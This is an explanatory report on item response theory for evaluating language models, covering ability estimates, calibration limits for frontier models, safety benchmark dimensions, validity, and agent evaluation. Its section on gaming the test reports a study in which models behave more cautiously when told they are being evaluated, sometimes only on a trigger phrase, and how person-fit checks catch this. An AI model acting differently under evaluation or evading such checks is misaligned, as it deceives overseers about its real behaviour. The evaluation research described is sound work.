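Suppose a test has four items of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. Model A passes only the two high-discrimination items, and model B passes only the other two. Both score 50%, but A's ability is about 0.86 and B's is about −0.86.

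The difficulty of the items a model passed doesn't appear on the right side of the equation. When two models take the same test, passing hard items instead of easy ones therefore earns no extra credit in itself. Li and colleagues' stronger WinoGrande model did better on harder items, but it benefited because those items also had higher discrimination. (In the three-parameter model, a correct answer far above a model's level actually counts for less, because it may be a guess.)

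In the Rasch model, every d is 1 and only the number of correct answers counts, so Jo and Wilson's objection doesn't apply to models that took the same items. But a mislabeled item counts as much as a sound one, as it does in average accuracy.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, but they don't show two models with equal accuracy and different abilities either. Accuracy and IRT ability mostly ranked the models alike, although IRT used fewer questions and separated some models that accuracy did not. Their example of a disagreement between the two measures is one Qwen model that had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability on the easier one. A Rasch model would also give it a lower ability on the easier task if the items of both tasks were on one scale. This is the correction for difficulty that Truong and colleagues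 want.

Another of Jo and Wilson's results supports the objection better. They scored the answers with two models that rate separate skills, and one gave much higher marks for social reasoning. That model allowed for failures caused by a lack of world knowledge, whereas the other counted them as failures of social reasoning. The conclusions therefore depended on the evaluators' assumptions about which skills were involved.

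For whole benchmarks, accuracy and ability often differ little in practice. Li and colleagues report correlations between the two of 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places, but ten places is not much in a list of over 3,000.

Some evidence suggests that the reordering is useful. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on GSM8K with rankings on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions and found a correlation of 0.74 when models were ranked by ability and 0.50 when they were ranked by accuracy. If ability predicts performance elsewhere better than accuracy does, an evaluator may reasonably prefer it, as long as they state which one they are reporting.

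Even with Rasch abilities, averaging across benchmarks can reverse the order that average accuracy gives. Suppose two benchmarks have only items of difficulty 0, and model A scores 95% and 50% while model B scores 75% on both. B has the higher average accuracy, 75% against 72.5%, but A has the higher average ability, about 1.47 against 1.10, because the Rasch scale stretches differences in accuracy near 100%. Neither order is wrong, but an evaluator has to decide whether exceptional performance on one benchmark should make up for mediocre performance on another.

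Truong and colleagues interpret ability in two ways in the ICML paper. They first describe it as the expected share of correct answers over all questions in the target domain. A Rasch ability can be converted into that share by averaging σ(θ − z) over the domain's items. Later they suggest that ability might measure how closely a model matches the internet text it was trained on, and that questions are hard when similar text is missing from the training data. They leave this idea for future studies to test. If it is right, a high score on a reasoning benchmark could mostly mean that the model had seen similar questions before.

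## Whether the method can be trusted for frontier models

The method is hardest to trust for frontier models, the most capable at any given time, because it estimates item difficulties from earlier models. Truong and colleagues calibrated their items on models from 2025 and earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than those.

### Calibration on weaker models

Suppose 90 calibration models all have an ability of 0, and an item has a difficulty of 4. Each model has a 1.8% chance of passing the item, so the chance that none does is about one in five. In that case, Truong and colleagues drop the item. If they keep it, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 for an item of difficulty 0. The items that could best separate two frontier models are therefore the most likely to be missing or badly calibrated.

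Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured what happens when the tested models are stronger than the earlier ones. They compared 11 ways of estimating a full-benchmark average from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one experiment, they learned from a random three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. In the other, they learned from the weakest half and tested on the best 30%. These are the average errors in percentage points for five of the methods:

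| Method, with 50 items | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, IRT estimate | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from earlier models how to turn answers on the 50 items into a full score, and it fails badly outside the range of its training data. The IRT methods are much more accurate there but no longer beat a plain average, even with more items. With 200 items, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and the two IRT estimates by 3.0 and 2.5, which suggests a bias in the IRT model.

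AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) starts from the average on the random items. It then predicts the new model's answers on all items from those of earlier models, and adjusts the average if the untested items look easier or harder than the tested ones. AIPW was more accurate than the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, even for stronger models. But running 100 random items instead of 50 cut the error to 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the sample also works better among similar models, but by their own averages, the regression with 50 items was off by 2.9 points and the plain average of 100 items by 3.3.

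The study did not test Rasch abilities or adaptive selection. When all models take the same items, errors in the estimated item difficulties can't change the order of the models' Rasch abilities. In an adaptive test, models can take different items, so these errors can make one model wrongly look better than another.

The number of calibration models also matters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation tools on response matrices simulated from six benchmarks under 18,000 conditions. They found that classical tools can become infeasible on large benchmarks, while tools that scale better can give unreliable rankings and item properties when there are few models or when abilities aren't normally distributed. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that py-irt,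 one of the more scalable tools, was much less accurate than the alternatives.

Truong and colleagues had few models per dataset and assumed that abilities were normally distributed. But they used expectation-maximization, a classical algorithm, so the warning about scalable tools does not directly apply to it.

Calibrating on more models can make estimates of item difficulty very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated all 14,042 MMLU items on two separate random groups of 500 open models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. But both groups had the same mix of weak and strong models, so the result doesn't show whether the difficulties hold for a model stronger than all of them.

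Discrimination is harder to estimate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split a group of up to 192 models in half and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Pulling extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 68%. These results support Truong's caution about complex statistical models when data are scarce, but the same study rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight of its benchmarks.

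In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong and colleagues acknowledge that language models are few and fairly alike, whereas human testing can recruit more people. They address the shortage with Beta-IRT, which needed far fewer calibration models in simulation, but this doesn't address how strong those models are. In the training experiments, the calibration models and the test models covered the same range of sizes. The researchers predicted results on the hard half of a benchmark from answers on the easy half, but they had already calibrated the hard items on other models of those sizes.

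They also say that the method is limited to established benchmarks because it needs previously calibrated items. The textbook chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab leaves the main question to students. One of its suggested projects, rated as four weeks' work for one person, is to measure how adaptive testing degrades when the calibration data come from a different generation of models.

### One ability or several

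In their 2025 ICML paper, Truong and colleagues gave each model a single ability across all 22 datasets and predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.83. Using a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUC to 0.87. They concluded that one ability explains the answers well, but a high AUC is weak evidence that models differ in only one way, because item difficulty supplies much of the predictive power in both cases.

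Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this more directly for safety. They ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated a separate ability for each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%:

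- Refusal strictness, based on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness, based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm, based on AdvBench and the health benchmark Health-ORSC.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. The Rasch model can't represent this pattern with one ability, because it assumes that a higher ability raises the chance of success on every item. The statistics that Truong and colleagues use to find faulty items could also flag sound OR-Bench-Hard questions if someone pooled them with HarmBench.

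The number of factors is less certain. One version of a standard test pointed to two, and the researchers say they can't clearly decide between two and three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by string matching (a search for set phrases), so the third factor may partly reflect the grading method. But the strong negative correlations alone rule out a single safety ability.

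Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyzed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two dominant dimensions, safety and general reasoning. A single ability score per model may therefore be a reasonable approximation for reasoning benchmarks, even if it fails when safety benchmarks are included.

Truong and colleagues have since become more careful. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, they claim that ability transfers between benchmarks only if the benchmarks have the same measurement objective, and the textbook lists the number of abilities needed as an open question.

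Adaptive testing saves fewer items when it has to measure several abilities. Under the Rasch model, 95% reliability requires at least 76 items per ability, or 228 for three. A rough estimate can require far fewer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. But with 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the study's eight benchmarks.

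### Whether the items measure the right thing

A test can be very precise and still measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab writes in its textbook chapter that "validity is the hard part," and explains that no statistical procedure can establish it without knowledge of the subject and a theory of what the test should measure. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, about 22% of which were released without even a definition of what they should measure.

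Truong also co-wrote *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) with Meera Desai and others. It studies this problem by adapting two checks from psychometrics to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to agree, and discriminant validity requires tests of different abilities not to agree too closely.

The safety results show why such checks are useful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are both supposed to measure refusal of harmful requests, and their results agree closely. Do-Not-Answer has the same stated purpose, but its results group with TruthfulQA's instead. Ai2 similarly found that BBQ, a test of social bias, depends much more on general reasoning than on safety. Estimating the difficulty of BBQ's questions more accurately would not make it a purer test of bias.

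Training on leaked questions also undermines validity, and ability estimates don't correct for it. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes 80 items of difficulty 0, and it has memorized 20 of them. On average, it will pass those 20 and half of the other 60, for a score of 62.5%. The Rasch estimate is then about 0.51, more than two standard errors too high.

### Models that change, and agents

Truong and colleagues use four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to show how their method can monitor a model's safety on AIR-Bench. The version names include only a month and day, and the paper dates version 0125 to January 2023. On that dating, ability rises from −0.63 in January to 0.79 in March and 0.99 in June, then falls to 0.02 in November. Truong and colleagues conclude that safety improved in the first half of 2023 and declined with the November update.

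But OpenAI released version 0125 in January 2024. The correct order is:

| Version | Release | Ability on AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 |
| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 |
| 0125 | January 2024 | −0.63 |

The large improvement in early 2023 disappears, and the decline continues through two updates. On an item of difficulty 0, the chance of a safe answer falls from 73% in June 2023 to 35% in January 2024. The ability estimates don't depend on the dates, so the mistake is in the interpretation, not the method. The later versions may also have refused fewer harmless requests, which AIR-Bench scores alone would not show.

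In the roadmap, Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation from their scope because the correct response depends on context and values, but their main example of efficient adaptive testing is AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark.

Benchmarks also change. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, older models were tested on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on all 1,055, according to Stanford AIMS. IRT suits this case well because the shared problems can link the two groups of models.

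Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools, are a harder case. The textbook leaves open what counts as an "item" for them. If an evaluator treats a whole task as one item, hours of work produce a single mark. If each step is an item, an early mistake can make all the later steps fail, which violates the IRT assumption that answers are independent once ability is fixed.

An agent's success also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Stanford AIMS points out that the estimated ability then partly reflects the scaffold. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has results on 500 tasks for 134 combinations of model and scaffold, not 134 independent models.

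### Models and developers that game the test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models were this cautious on every HarmBench item, only in their weakest category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

IRT includes a check for such behavior called person-fit. It adds up ln p for every item the model passes and ln(1 − p) for every item it fails, then compares the total with the one expected at the model's estimated ability. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit caught 90% of runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because the answers in those runs look like a safer model's. Comparing the new ability estimate with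 an earlier one caught 84% of those runs. The models in all these tests were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch.

Adaptive testing weakens person-fit checks, which test whether a model's pattern of passes and failures matches its estimated ability. If a model has a 95% chance of passing an item, failing it adds about −3.0 to the log-likelihood and passing it adds about −0.05, so a surprising failure stands out. At 50%, a pass and a failure both add about −0.69. An adaptive Rasch test picks items as close to 50% as it can, so it produces almost no evidence about person-fit unless the evaluator adds some easy and hard items.

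Developers can also game an adaptive test. If the item difficulties are public and the test always picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the model's estimated ability, a developer who roughly knows that ability can work out which items are likely to come up. Training a model on 50 likely items is much easier than training it on thousands.

*Strategic Evaluation* (2026), by Truong, Serena Wang and colleagues, proposes private benchmarks to give developers better incentives. *Design*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS's textbook, explains the reasoning with a game in which the evaluator announces the rules and the developer then decides what to train for. Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the benchmark contains three of them. A developer can either bring the model to 100% on three tasks and leave it at 0% on the rest, or bring it to 60% on all ten. If the benchmark tasks are public, training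 only on those three gives a score of 100%, compared with 60% for broad training. If the evaluator draws the tasks at random and keeps them secret, the expected score from training on only three tasks falls to 30%, so broad training is the better choice.

If hidden items always come from the same narrow kind of task, developers can learn what kind it is and train for it. The chapter therefore recommends publishing a description of the ability and some sample tests, while keeping the real items and the way of generating them private. But outsiders then can't check the answer key, as Truong and colleagues did to find many faulty questions in public benchmarks. They also have to trust the evaluator to treat every developer alike, which Stanford AIMS lists as a requirement for a good evaluator.

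### Current use and a prediction contest

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, already compares frontier models on a scale of this general kind. It combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale with a statistical model similar in spirit to IRT, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain in a blog post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Whole benchmarks take the place of items. This helps with the shortage of hard items, since new benchmarks can extend the scale upward as long as some models have been tested on both old and new ones. But a single scale can't show whether two models with the same score have different strengths, and the index doesn't shorten the benchmarks themselves.

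Truong and others have also organized a contest to test predictions on new items, described in Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*. From September to November 2026, teams submitted code that took a description of an AI system and a question, and estimated the probability that the system would answer correctly. The questions were not in the public training data, so teams couldn't look up their difficulties. Each system was a specific combination of model, scaffold and reasoning setting.

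The organizers score each prediction by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, then average the scores for each system. This average is the Brier score, and lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the system answers correctly and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when the system being predicted is very strong. If that system answers 90% of questions correctly, always predicting 0.9 scores 0.09.

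Unlike the AUC in Truong's earlier subset experiment, the Brier score gets worse when an ability estimate is far too high, so it is a better test of such estimates. Scoring each system separately could also show whether predictions get worse for the strongest systems. The organizers planned to begin their analysis on December 1, 2026, and have not yet published results.
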